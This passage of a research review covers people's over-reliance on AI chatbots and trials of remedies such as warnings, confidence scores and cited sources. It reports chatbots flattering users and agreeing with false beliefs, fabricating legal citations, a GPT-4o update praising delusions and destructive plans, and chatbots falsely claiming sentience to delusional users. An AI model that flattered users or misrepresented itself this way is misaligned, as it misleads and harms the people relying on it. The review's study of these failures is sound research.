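Flattery can therefore raise trust while making the advice worse. Training may also increase flattery, because developers train models on people's ratings and participants rated the flattering replies more highly. Cheng and colleagues suggest changing how developers train and test models, as well as adding disclaimers warning users about flattery.

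### Warmth and accuracy

A chatbot's manner can also be linked to how often it is right. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, trained five models, including GPT-4o and two versions of Meta's Llama, to give warmer replies. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 replies from real conversations with more empathy, informality and validating language, while keeping the meaning the same. They trained the models on the rewritten replies, then compared the warmer models with the originals on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

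The warm models' error rate was 7.4 percentage points higher on average, with increases of 8.6 points on medical questions and 4.9 on trivia. The average increase is considerable, since the original models were wrong on between 4% and 35% of questions, depending on the model and the subject. The paper's abstract gives an increase of 10 to 30 points, which presumably describes particular models or kinds of message, since it is higher than the average for any of the four subjects.

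The accuracy gap varied with what the user wrote. It grew to 11.9 points when the user mentioned feeling sad and shrank to 5.2 points when the user expressed admiration for the model. It was 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief, such as that London is the capital of France, so the warm models were also more sycophantic. The effect of sadness is worrying because people are more likely to confide in a chatbot they find caring, so they may get the least accurate answers when they are upset.

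Ibrahim and colleagues tested several other explanations for the warm models' errors. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except that the smallest did worse on knowledge, so training had not simply made them less capable. Their replies were shorter, but this accounted for little of the difference in error rates. Three of the models were also trained on replies rewritten in a cold style, and their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower, so retraining alone doesn't explain the warm models' errors.

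The experiment shows that training models to be warm can reduce their accuracy, but not that it always does. Part of the explanation may be the kind of warmth the researchers trained. Validating language is close to agreement, so the models may have learned to agree with people as well as to be kind to them. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest training models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as replies from skilled therapists, though nobody yet knows whether this would keep them accurate. Instructing models to be warm, without retraining them, had a smaller and less consistent effect. The models also date from 2024, and companies may now use better methods.

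If warm chatbots do make more errors, people can over-rely on them without trusting them any more than cold ones. Suppose a model gets 20 of 100 questions wrong and its warm version gets 27 wrong. In the multiple-choice experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, participants accepted about 78% of wrong answers. At that rate, people would accept about 16 wrong answers from the original model and 21 from the warm one. If the gap between the models were 12 points, as it was when users said they were sad, people would accept about 25 from the warm one.

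The main experiments on perceived sentience and factual advice could not have detected this, because the researchers kept the advice equally accurate whatever participants believed about the chatbot. If people rely equally on a humanlike chatbot and a plain one, that is reassuring only if both are equally accurate, since people should rely less on a chatbot that makes more mistakes. A humanlike chatbot may well make more, because in the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, friendlier settings also made the model more sycophantic.

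Flattery worked just as well in a neutral tone, so sounding detached is not a reason to trust a chatbot. Someone who learned to distrust a warm tone might avoid some factual errors but could still mistake a flattering answer for an impartial one.

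## Records and cases from real use

Investors who started using a chatbot on one American platform bought more index funds and became better diversified, so relying on it probably helped them. The clearest records of over-reliance are the more than 2,000 court cases in which a party relied on material that AI had made up. But no record shows how common over-reliance is. Chat logs rarely show whether the advice was good or what the user did next, and the best-documented cases became known only because something went wrong.

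### Investors who followed a chatbot's advice

In *Generative AI and Retail Investment*, Baldinger (2026) studied customers of Mezzi, a wealth-management platform that introduced an assistant based on ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2024. The data link investors' questions and the assistant's answers to the trades investors then made. Arpit Gupta, the New York University finance professor who supervised the research, reports in *Your Portfolio on AI* (2026) that the data include about 70,000 pairs of questions and answers.

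Investors asked about buying a fund in 3.5% of their questions, but the assistant recommended buying one in 18% of its answers. When the assistant recommended a purchase, investors made it within ten trading days 36% of the time. That figure overstates the assistant's influence if some of them would have made the purchase anyway.

To estimate the influence itself, Baldinger used a staggered difference-in-differences design. Simply comparing investors who use the assistant with those who don't would be misleading, because the two groups may always have invested differently. Comparing the same people before and after they start would be misleading too, because a fall in the stock market might push everyone towards safer investments. The design combines the two comparisons:

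effect = change among people who start using the assistant − change over the same months among people who haven't started

For example, suppose one group starts using the assistant in March, and index funds then rise from 33% to 43% of its purchases. Over the same months, they rise from 30% to 32% among people who won't start until July. The second group's 2-point rise estimates how much the first group's share would have risen without the assistant, so the assistant's estimated effect is the remaining 8 points. The design is "staggered" because people start in different months, which lets the researcher make this comparison many times and average the results.

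Baldinger's actual estimate was an increase of 7.6 percentage points, or about 23% of the share before adoption. The rise appeared in the month people started using the assistant and was still there nine months later. An index fund spreads money over all the companies in a market index, so one company's failure does little damage. Baldinger calculates that the better diversification added 0.43 percentage points to expected return at the same level of risk, or about $430 a year on a $100,000 portfolio, and 1.01 points for less diversified investors. Both figures are expected returns rather than realized profits.

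The estimate assumes that both groups would have changed in the same way without the assistant. Their similar trends beforehand support this assumption. But someone who decides to sort out their finances might start using the assistant and buy an index fund in the same month, and the estimate would include the purchase as an effect of the assistant.

A change to the assistant's instructions makes that explanation less likely. In December 2025 the platform told the assistant to recommend specific investments more often, and in January it reversed the change. The share of answers with an explicit recommendation rose from 18% to 33% and then fell to 6%. Funds' share of purchases rose by 8 percentage points and then fell by 8. Investors did not choose the timing, although many people also rearrange their savings around the turn of the year.

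An investor who distrusted this assistant's advice and ignored it would, on average, have missed this gain in expected return, so trusting a chatbot too little can also be harmful. But the investors did well because the advice was mostly good, and they may not have been able to tell good advice from bad. In the index-fund experiment by Greubel and colleagues, people also followed a chatbot's advice when it recommended the worse fund.

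The quality of AI financial advice depends on what people ask for. *AI Financial Advice* (Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues, 2026) found that following GPT-5.2's advice would lead people to hold more diversified funds and larger savings. In *AI Managed Household Portfolios* (Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan, 2026), researchers asked several models for stock recommendations every day. The models chose undiversified portfolios, mainly of companies getting media attention. Those portfolios did not reliably beat the market once the researchers adjusted for the kinds of stock they held.

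Investors would also be wrong to assume that a chatbot treats everyone alike. GPT-5.2 recommended that men and women put different proportions of their money into stocks. Choukhmane and colleagues found that two thirds of the difference arose because men and women wrote different prompts, and the other third came from attaching a gender to identical prompts. On Mezzi, 54% of the assistant's recommendations were for a single Vanguard fund. Gupta thinks this preference probably comes from Reddit, where Vanguard has many enthusiasts. The fund is a sensible choice for many people, but the assistant may recommend it more because it was popular in the training text than because of a comparison with the alternatives.

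Researchers can also use outages to estimate what people would do without a chatbot. WashU Olin's *ChatGPT can level the playing field for retail investors* (2025) describes a study in which researchers used ChatGPT to score the tone of 19 years of companies' calls with investors. Small investors' trades tracked those scores when ChatGPT was working but not when it was down. The researchers did not have the investors' conversations with ChatGPT, so they could not tell who had used it or what answers they got.

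### Conversations in which people hand over their judgement

Most chat logs have no trading records attached, so researchers have to infer from the conversation whether somebody relied on the chatbot. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) did this in *Who's in Charge?* for 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude, when they wrote the paper. The team looked for three risks and rated each as absent, mild, moderate or severe.

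| Risk | Moderate | Severe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distorted beliefs | Claude supports questionable beliefs or gives biased information | Claude confirms delusions or makes things up |
| Distorted value judgements | The user regularly asks Claude what is right or wrong | The user systematically leaves moral judgements to Claude |
| Distorted actions | The user regularly hands over significant but separate decisions | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life |

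To protect users' privacy, AI models read the conversations. Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed those irrelevant to these risks, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 rated the rest and, where it found a moderate or severe risk, looked for signs that the harm had happened. It then wrote summaries, which software grouped by similarity.

The most common of the three severe risks, Claude confirming delusions or making things up, occurred in only 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. But these averages include programming, which made up about 40% of conversations and seldom involved any of the risks. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least one moderate or severe risk. The figure was about 5% for health and wellness, and also for society and culture.

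The rates are rough. Opus's ratings came within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but that is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A program that rated everything "mild" would come within one level of every human rating except "severe". Even a few mistakes matter when something is this rare. If Opus wrongly rated one harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, about two thirds of the 0.076% would be false alarms.

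Opus found signs that people had adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018%. In some of the second group, people had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted, then expressed regret with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Sharma and colleagues regard these figures as minimums, because most people who regret following advice won't return to the chatbot to say so. That is plausible, although false alarms would inflate the figures.

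When Claude risked distorting someone's beliefs, it most often did so by agreeing with what the person already thought. It rarely fabricated facts outright. Users usually asked for this agreement, with questions such as "am I wrong", and seldom argued with the answer.

Signs of actual harm were more common when users treated Claude as an authority or were emotionally attached to it. These are the closest proxies in the logs for perceived impartiality and perceived sentience, but they are loose ones. Users who deferred to Claude most often treated it as an expert or mentor, and someone can respect a mentor without thinking them impartial. People can also grow attached to a chatbot without believing it has feelings, as many of the users interviewed by Manoli and colleagues did. Distress could also explain part of the pattern, because people in a crisis may be more likely both to become attached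 and to make decisions they regret.

In a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs. Ratings were well below average only when users showed signs of distorted actions or value judgements, which often included regret. Risky conversations also became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but this may only reflect a change in who was leaving ratings.

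None of this measures how often people over-rely on AI, because the researchers didn't know whether the advice was good. A shy person who sends a message exactly as Claude wrote it may be relying on Claude sensibly. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of people's conversations with AI companions, quotes a participant who had discussed a troubled relationship with the AI and told it that if the couple broke up, "I'll hold you responsible". The remark shows that the advice mattered to the participant, but not whether they followed it or would have been better off ignoring it.

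### Invented citations in court

Court filings are much firmer evidence that people relied on wrong answers, because a judge can look up a cited case and find that it doesn't exist. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public list of court decisions involving such citations. On 10 October 2026 it contained 2,184 cases, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to the legal-technology vendor Vaquill.

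Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on hallucinated material, usually a fake citation. An opponent's accusation is not enough. The database also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed, so its total slightly overstates the number of established cases. The total leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed or that no court mentioned in a decision.

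The list has tripled in less than ten months. At the end of 2025 it had about 712 decisions, about 90% of which courts had written that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Some of the growth may come from more lawyers using AI, judges checking more citations, and more people sending Charlotin examples, so it doesn't measure how much more careless lawyers have become. Courts don't record how many filings people prepare with AI, so we can't work out how often those filings contain invented citations.

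Specialised legal research tools that retrieve documents before answering still hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%, according to a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). A lawyer who knows that ChatGPT invents cases might trust such a tool too much.

Many of the people responsible had a professional duty to check their sources and a good deal to lose. Citizen Digital's *Courts cracking down on AI-assisted legal briefs* reports that some lawyers still won because the rest of their argument was right, but a New York judge complained that the invented opinions wasted time and money and harmed the judges falsely named as having written them. Low stakes in experiments are therefore not the only reason people accept false answers.

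The decisions show that lawyers relied on chatbots, but not that they trusted them. A lawyer may have believed a citation or may have been too rushed to look it up, much as some participants in the computer-security study followed instructions they doubted. Lawyers are unlikely to have relied on a chatbot's list of precedents because they thought it had feelings. Some may have thought of the chatbot as an objective machine, but a correctly formatted citation with plausible names and dates could mislead someone who didn't.

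### The flattering version of GPT-4o

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, although not all of them would have used the new version in those few days.

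OpenAI gave too much weight to users' thumbs-up ratings when training a ChatGPT model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). This fits Sharma and colleagues' findings on ratings of Claude and shows that training on users' ratings can increase flattery in a real product.

The episode is also evidence that people sometimes notice flattery. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread reports that the model was praising almost any idea, including delusions and destructive plans. But in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants were as likely to call a flattering chatbot objective as a critical one. ChatGPT's flattery may have been easier to notice because it was more blatant. Users who took the praise as honest had no reason to complain, so we can't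 tell from the complaints what share of users recognized the flattery. We also don't know how many people acted on bad advice during those days.

### People who believed a chatbot was conscious

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* examines the logs of 19 people, all of whom treated a chatbot as sentient. Some took drastic steps. One believed that the chatbot was sentient, that OpenAI was committing genocide, and that the company's employees therefore had to be killed. This person died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Another asked a chatbot for a ritual message that would preserve its personality despite its safeguards. The user pasted the message into one conversation after another, and the chatbot wrote that this had produced "emergent behavior". A third tried to found a church. Journalists had investigated some of the cases and confirmed the events in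 the logs.

The researchers had a language model label all 391,562 messages and checked a sample of 560 by hand. The model's labels matched theirs almost as well as theirs matched one another's. The model's labels showed delusional thinking in 15.5% of users' messages and signs of sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages. The chatbots misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages.

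That last figure complicates the theory that perceived sentience causes over-trust, because over-trust could instead lead people to perceive sentience. Someone who already believes whatever a chatbot writes will also believe it when it claims to be conscious. The two could also reinforce each other. Messages expressing romantic interest or friendship tended to occur close to claims of sentience, and conversations continued for much longer after such messages. But people already absorbed in a conversation may be more likely both to express affection and to keep writing.

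The sample can't show how often such beliefs lead to harm, because the researchers recruited people who said a chatbot had harmed them, many from a support group, and left out logs that showed no delusions. Other records have similar limits. The same paper cites a review of psychiatrists' case notes that found 38 patients whose mental health a chatbot may have worsened, and seven lawsuits filed against OpenAI in November 2025 that included unproven claims of delusions and suicide. In all these cases, some of the people might have become ill without a chatbot, since delusions about machines are much older than computers. A 1919 psychiatric paper describes patients who believed that a machine was influencing them, with parts such as invisible wires connected to the bed.

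Newer chatbots may claim consciousness less often. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), people reviewed chatbots' responses to delusional users. One reviewer noted that GPT-4o "claimed consciousness" and told the user to stay with it, while another wrote that GPT-5 calmed the user's delusions and avoided such claims. But GPT-5 was not consistently better, sometimes appearing to endorse a user's conspiracy theory just before correcting it.

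Most people who believe that an existing AI is sentient probably never come to this kind of harm. About one in six American adults, or tens of millions of people, say they believe this. If the belief alone led people to follow a chatbot into delusion, cases like these would be so common that researchers wouldn't need a support group to find them.

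## Trials of ways to match reliance to accuracy

Most of the remedies researchers have tried either change little or make people warier of right and wrong advice alike. Confidence scores and links to sources have done better in some trials, but only when high confidence or a citation actually indicated that the answer was right. Having the chatbot ask questions before it answers led people to accept more wrong advice.

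A good remedy makes people reject wrong advice more often without making them reject more correct advice. Many trials measure only one of these effects. If a warning halves the number of wrong answers people accept but also halves the number of correct answers they accept, it has only lowered their trust, and they would be better off without it unless the chatbot is often wrong.

### Warning labels

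A label that warns people about flattery makes them trust a flattering chatbot slightly less, but may not stop it from influencing them. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o that treated whatever they had done as justified. About a quarter saw no label, and the others saw one of three banners above the chat. The first read, "This chatbot is AI, not human." The second warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong". The third added that this harms people's relationships and well-being.

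The first banner had no significant effect on anything the researchers measured. The table shows the effects of the other two banners, compared with no label, in standard deviations (Cohen's d).

| Measure | Flattery warning | Flattery warning with harms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trust in the chatbot's morality | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in the chatbot's performance | −0.11 | −0.11 |
| Perceived objectivity | −0.11 | −0.11 |
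| Willingness to use the chatbot again | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Feeling in the right | −0.08 (not significant) | −0.09 (not significant) |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | +0.06 (not significant) | −0.01 (not significant) |

The paper's title slightly overstates these results. The warnings' estimated effect on feeling in the right was nearly as large as their effect on perceived objectivity, although only the second was statistically significant. The researchers had decided in advance to call a warning ineffective only if the data ruled out an improvement of 0.15 or more. For feeling in the right, the data were compatible with improvements of up to 0.19 and 0.20, so the result is inconclusive. Any benefit was small, however, and for the longest warning the data did rule out a 0.15 improvement in willingness to repair the relationship.

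The trial is also a weak test of whether people follow chatbots because they see them as impartial. The warnings barely reduced perceived objectivity, so people's opinions of their own conduct probably wouldn't have changed visibly even if perceived objectivity mattered a good deal.

Ibrahim and colleagues offer three explanations for the warnings' limited effect. Flattery may work by making people feel understood and cared for, and the warnings didn't change those feelings. People may also accept that flattery sways others but doubt that it sways them. Finally, a warning may make people wrongly think they understand the chatbot, which could lead them to rely on it more. The paper cites Puppart and Aru's literacy trial for this last explanation, but the lesson in that trial made students reject more of ChatGPT's correct answers, which is nearly the opposite of relying on it more.

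Everyone in the labelling trial talked to the flattering chatbot, so we can't tell whether the warnings would also have made people discount honest advice.

General warnings about mistakes have worked no better. In *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026) gave 186 medical students three ambiguous cases, then showed them advice attributed to ChatGPT that disagreed with their diagnosis. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with a prominent warning and 15.3% without one. Because students already ignored most of the advice, a warning had little room to lower that rate, and the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a sizeable effect in either direction.

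Stronger appeals to be sceptical can backfire. In two experiments described in TRR 318's *Do warnings help with detecting incorrect advice from AI?*, Tobias Peters and Ingrid Scharlau had people classify images with help from an AI whose advice got worse over time. Urging people to distrust the advice did not improve their performance and tended to worsen it.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared a disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain passages, and answers that left readers to draw the conclusion, in a trial with 400 people. According to the review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), people followed wrong advice less often but generally became no better at telling right advice from wrong.

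### Confidence scores and hedged wording

A confidence score is the stated chance that an answer is right, given as a percentage or a word such as "high". Scores are well calibrated if they match the results, so that about 80% of the answers with a score of 80% are right. To be useful, scores also have to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. If a model was right 70% of the time and gave every answer a score of 70%, its scores would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help anyone decide which answers to reject.

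In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, presented at a 2026 AI conference, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested the effects of informative and misleading confidence scores. In their experiment, 184 people answered 20 logic puzzles, saw advice from a simulated AI, and could then change their answers. The advice was right half the time and came with high, medium or low confidence. The confidence matched the advice in eight puzzles (high for right advice, low for wrong advice), was reversed in seven, and was medium in five.

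The advice raised accuracy by 20 percentage points when its confidence scores matched its accuracy, but by only 2 points when the scores were reversed. Informative scores helped people both accept right advice and reject wrong advice, according to a rough conversion of the published odds. People who started with a wrong answer took right advice about 65% of the time when its confidence was high, but only about 15% when it was low. People who started with a right answer switched to wrong advice about 30% of the time when its confidence was high and 12% when it was low.

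We would expect these figures if people simply followed confident advice and ignored hesitant advice. Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants may have sensed when the confidence was misleading, because they rated advice as slightly more useful when its confidence matched its accuracy (2.21 against 2.09 on a four-point scale). But participants' puzzle answers show little sign of this. Everyone also saw the same puzzles in the same order, so some of the 18-point gap could come from differences between the puzzles.

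Scores like these would help chatbot users only if chatbots could produce them. The models that Steyvers and colleagues tested had some of the necessary information, but the confidence a model states in writing can be less reliable. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), six leading models tried to identify the age of a text's author. For five of them, stated confidence either had no relation to correctness or was higher for wrong answers. This was a single narrow and unusual task, and the same models may be better at judging their answers to factual questions.

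Training a model to hold conversations can make its confidence less accurate. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that in a small version of Llama 3.1, this training widened the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy from 35 to 51 percentage points. The models tested judged an answer more accurately when it appeared in the user's message instead of their own. A developer could therefore get more accurate confidence scores by putting the model's answer in a user message and asking the model to assess it.

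Hedged wording conveys the same information less precisely. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) summarises earlier research in which people relied less on wrong answers that began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but", although the effect depended on the phrase. *How the chatbot earns your Trust* (Witten, 2025) describes a student project at Aalborg University in which some of the 24 participants found a hesitant chatbot more honest and human, and some lost trust in one that was too assertive. On average, though, participants found confident answers more credible.

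Models seldom hedge by default, and their hedges are often inconsistent. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026) cites evidence that models were less likely to explain probabilities when a situation was more serious or the user sounded anxious, which is when an honest estimate matters most. It also cites a further training method that brought models' hedges closer to their actual confidence.

Showing uncertainty in more detail is not necessarily better. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared several ways of marking doubtful parts of an answer. When individual words or pieces of words were marked, people agreed with the AI more often but did not get better at finding its errors. People who saw marks on the relations between parts of the answer clicked fewer links and did fewer web searches, and seem to have treated the marks as a substitute for checking.

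### Sources and contradictions

Links to accurate sources come closer to matching people's reliance to a chatbot's accuracy than any warning label does. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), 308 Americans answered eight difficult questions with help from Theta, the fictitious chatbot that Chen and colleagues later used in their experiment with videos. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither.

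| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 67% | 78% |
| Explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Sources | 73% | 68% |
| Explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

People accepted so many wrong answers partly because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong unaided. Explanations made people accept more of both right and wrong answers, much as longer explanations did in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues. Sources alone raised acceptance of right answers by 6 points and lowered acceptance of wrong ones by 10. But chatbots nearly always explain their answers, so the more realistic comparison is between explanations with and without sources. Adding sources to explanations helped less, raising acceptance of right answers by 2 points and lowering acceptance of wrong ones by 6.

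Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong but gave sources, participants who clicked got 37% of the questions right, compared with 24% for those who didn't. Participants chose whether to click, so some of this difference may reflect how careful they were. Twenty-nine participants said they had disagreed with Theta when it gave no sources, which means they treated the links themselves as a sign of quality.

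That habit is dangerous when a wrong answer comes with a citation. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) examined 736 answers by doctors to medical cases. Doctors who started with a wrong answer switched to the model's right one 77% of the time if it had a supporting citation and 34% if it didn't. Doctors who started with a right answer kept it against wrong advice 35% of the time if the advice had a citation and 92% if it didn't. Other differences between the cases with and without citations may explain part of these gaps.

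The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Kim and colleagues found that the sources in their study were all real and relevant, and mostly accurate, so anyone who opened one could discover that Theta was wrong. A citation that appears to support wrong advice does not help readers find the error. Sources therefore help most when they are independent of the chatbot's mistake and people read them.

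Contradictions can also alert people to errors. Three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers happened to contradict themselves. One contained the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, followed by populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Participants accepted 70% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83% of those with consistent ones. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment couldn't measure how often people would reject a right answer because of one. The later video about how language models work made people more sensitive to contradictions but didn't improve their scores.

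### Lessons about AI

A short lesson on how ChatGPT works made Estonian students more suspicious of its answers but not much better at judging them. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave 36 students in their last year of school eight mathematical puzzles with answers from ChatGPT, half of which were wrong. Nineteen of the students first read a text about how ChatGPT works and its limitations, with examples of its mistakes and tips for using it. The others read only a general introduction.

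Students who had read the lesson accepted 49% of the wrong answers, compared with 56% in the other group, but this difference was not significant. They also rejected 37% of the right answers, compared with 19% in the other group, a significant difference. If people responded in the same way to a chatbot that is wrong on 12 of 100 questions, those who had read the lesson would accept about one fewer wrong answer and reject about 16 more right ones. Some would work out the right answer anyway, but the chatbot would have helped them little.

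Puppart and Aru doubt that the lesson caused a general aversion to ChatGPT, because students would then have accepted fewer wrong answers as well as fewer right ones. But the students did accept somewhat fewer wrong answers, and an experiment with 36 students could easily have missed a real decrease. Students who spent longer deciding also rejected more answers, both right and wrong, so thinking for longer may have made them more doubtful without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones.

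Practice may work better than reading. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) tested a two-hour workshop with French pupils aged 13 to 15. Pupils learned how language models fail, then practised writing prompts, judging the answers and asking again. Two days later, these pupils and a group who had not attended the workshop solved science problems with a chatbot. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, and half the prompts left out information the chatbot needed.

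The workshop made pupils more selective. Those who attended used 52% of the poor prompts, compared with 67% in the other group, but about the same share of the good ones (74% compared with 79%). After using a poor prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59% of the time, compared with 28% in the other group. Whether they judged the chatbot's answers correct also depended more on whether the prompt had been good, and their final scores were modestly higher.

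This is one of the more encouraging results of 2026, but the evidence is limited. The researchers assigned whole classes by timetable, and the final comparison included 76 pupils who attended the workshop and 40 who didn't. They also left out 27 pupils who attended but missed the test. Choosing a better prompt reduces the number of bad answers a pupil sees, which is useful but different from rejecting a bad answer that looks good.

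People can also be selective by not asking a chatbot certain questions at all. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues showed Australian adults without a university education a short animation or a set of images about asking ChatGPT health questions. Both made people less inclined to ask it about riskier problems, but not about minor ones. The trial measured only what people intended to do.

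Even after long training, people can still be misled by a chatbot's errors. NEJM Clinician describes a trial in which 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI could consult ChatGPT about six fictitious patients. The doctors scored significantly lower when the researchers had inserted errors into its suggestions. All the doctors had taken the course, so the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

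### Effort, pay and feedback

Another approach, called cognitive forcing, makes people think before they accept an answer, for example by requiring them to write their own first. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reports that such methods have reduced over-reliance more dependably than explanations in single-decision tasks, but that three of them failed when 373 people assessed the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. It also cites five studies in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone.

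Answering first can't be a complete remedy, because most experiments on reliance already require it and participants still often gave up right answers for wrong ones. The type of obstacle may also matter. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), people reviewed an AI's plans and drafts. Those prompted to examine the AI's assumptions missed the fewest errors, while those prompted to ask "what if" missed the most.

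Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, tested six obstacles to using a chatbot on 24 people doing short writing tasks. One made users draft their own reply before they saw the chatbot's, and another showed the chatbot's reply only while they held down four keys. All six made the tasks slower and more laborious, but they also made people feel that the writing was more their own. The study did not test whether people rejected wrong advice. A company might hesitate to add such obstacles when its users can switch to a chatbot without them.

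Paying people for correct answers gives them a reason to make an effort. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants could consult a model that the researchers chose because it usually got the study's questions wrong. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that participants with access to the model got 9% of the questions right, or 16% when they were paid for accuracy. Those without access got 27% right. Access also cut the share of "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3%, and payment raised it only to 8%.

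Payment combined with feedback had a larger effect in an experiment in Shaw and Nave's *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*. Half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the AI's faulty advice, while the other half rejected 20%, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. They still seem to have benefited from good advice, since Shaw and Nave report that accurate AI amplified the gains from the incentives.

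The feedback may have mattered more than the money. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who learned the correct answer after each question matched their reliance to the model's accuracy. Chatbot users rarely get such feedback. A programmer soon sees whether code runs, but someone who asks about a symptom or a quarrel may never learn whether the advice was right.

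### Changing how the chatbot behaves

A chatbot that declines to answer when its answer is doubtful protects even users who believe everything it tells them. Kalai and colleagues tried an answer-twice check, which removed about two thirds of Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers and a seventh of its right ones. If users accepted its answers at the rates in Steyvers and colleagues' multiple-choice experiments, the check would reduce the wrong answers they accept from about 22 to 7 per 100 questions, and the right answers from about 61 to 52.

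This is a projection, not a trial, and people might trust the remaining answers more after seeing the chatbot decline some questions. The benefit also depends on what they do after a refusal. Looking the answer up would only take time, but they could undo the benefit by asking a less cautious chatbot.

Another common proposal is to train models to disagree with users who are wrong. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues that current training rewards certainty and sycophancy, and it proposes changes but doesn't test them on users. Disagreement alone wouldn't be enough, because a chatbot that contradicted people whether or not they were right would be no more informative than one that always agreed.

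*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) found that having a chatbot ask questions before answering made people less careful. In the trial, 180 people faced everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock, with a list of firm requirements. For half of them, the chatbot first asked two questions about their preferences and tailored its answer to their replies. Two in three of the answers broke one requirement. A flawed answer might respect someone's wish to have a professional install the lock but miss the one-week deadline.

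| | Without questions | With questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Wrong answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Time spent reading the answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

The chatbot's questions raised acceptance of right and wrong answers by similar amounts. Only the increase for right answers was justified, because those answers now suited people's preferences. People were also more likely to accept an error in a part of the decision that the chatbot had asked about (60%) than in another part (43%).

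When the chatbot asked questions, people felt that it understood them better and felt less need to double-check its answers, but their ratings of trust did not change significantly. A chatbot can therefore increase over-reliance by seeming attentive, even if a trust questionnaire doesn't detect it. The trial did not measure whether people thought the chatbot had feelings, and the effect could occur without that belief.

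Zheng and colleagues' chatbot asked people what they wanted, which gave them no reason to doubt its recommendations. Questions that prompt people to reason about a model's answer might have the opposite effect. In research the team cites, such questions helped people spot flawed claims.

### Laws that require disclosure

California's SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, requires operators to disclose that a chatbot is an AI when users might otherwise take it for a person. Ibrahim and colleagues also cite New York's S9051B, a bill on AI companion features considered unsafe for minors. In their trial, a plain statement that the chatbot was AI changed neither people's trust in it nor its influence on them, so there is little reason to expect such a notice to reduce over-reliance among people who already know they are talking to an AI.

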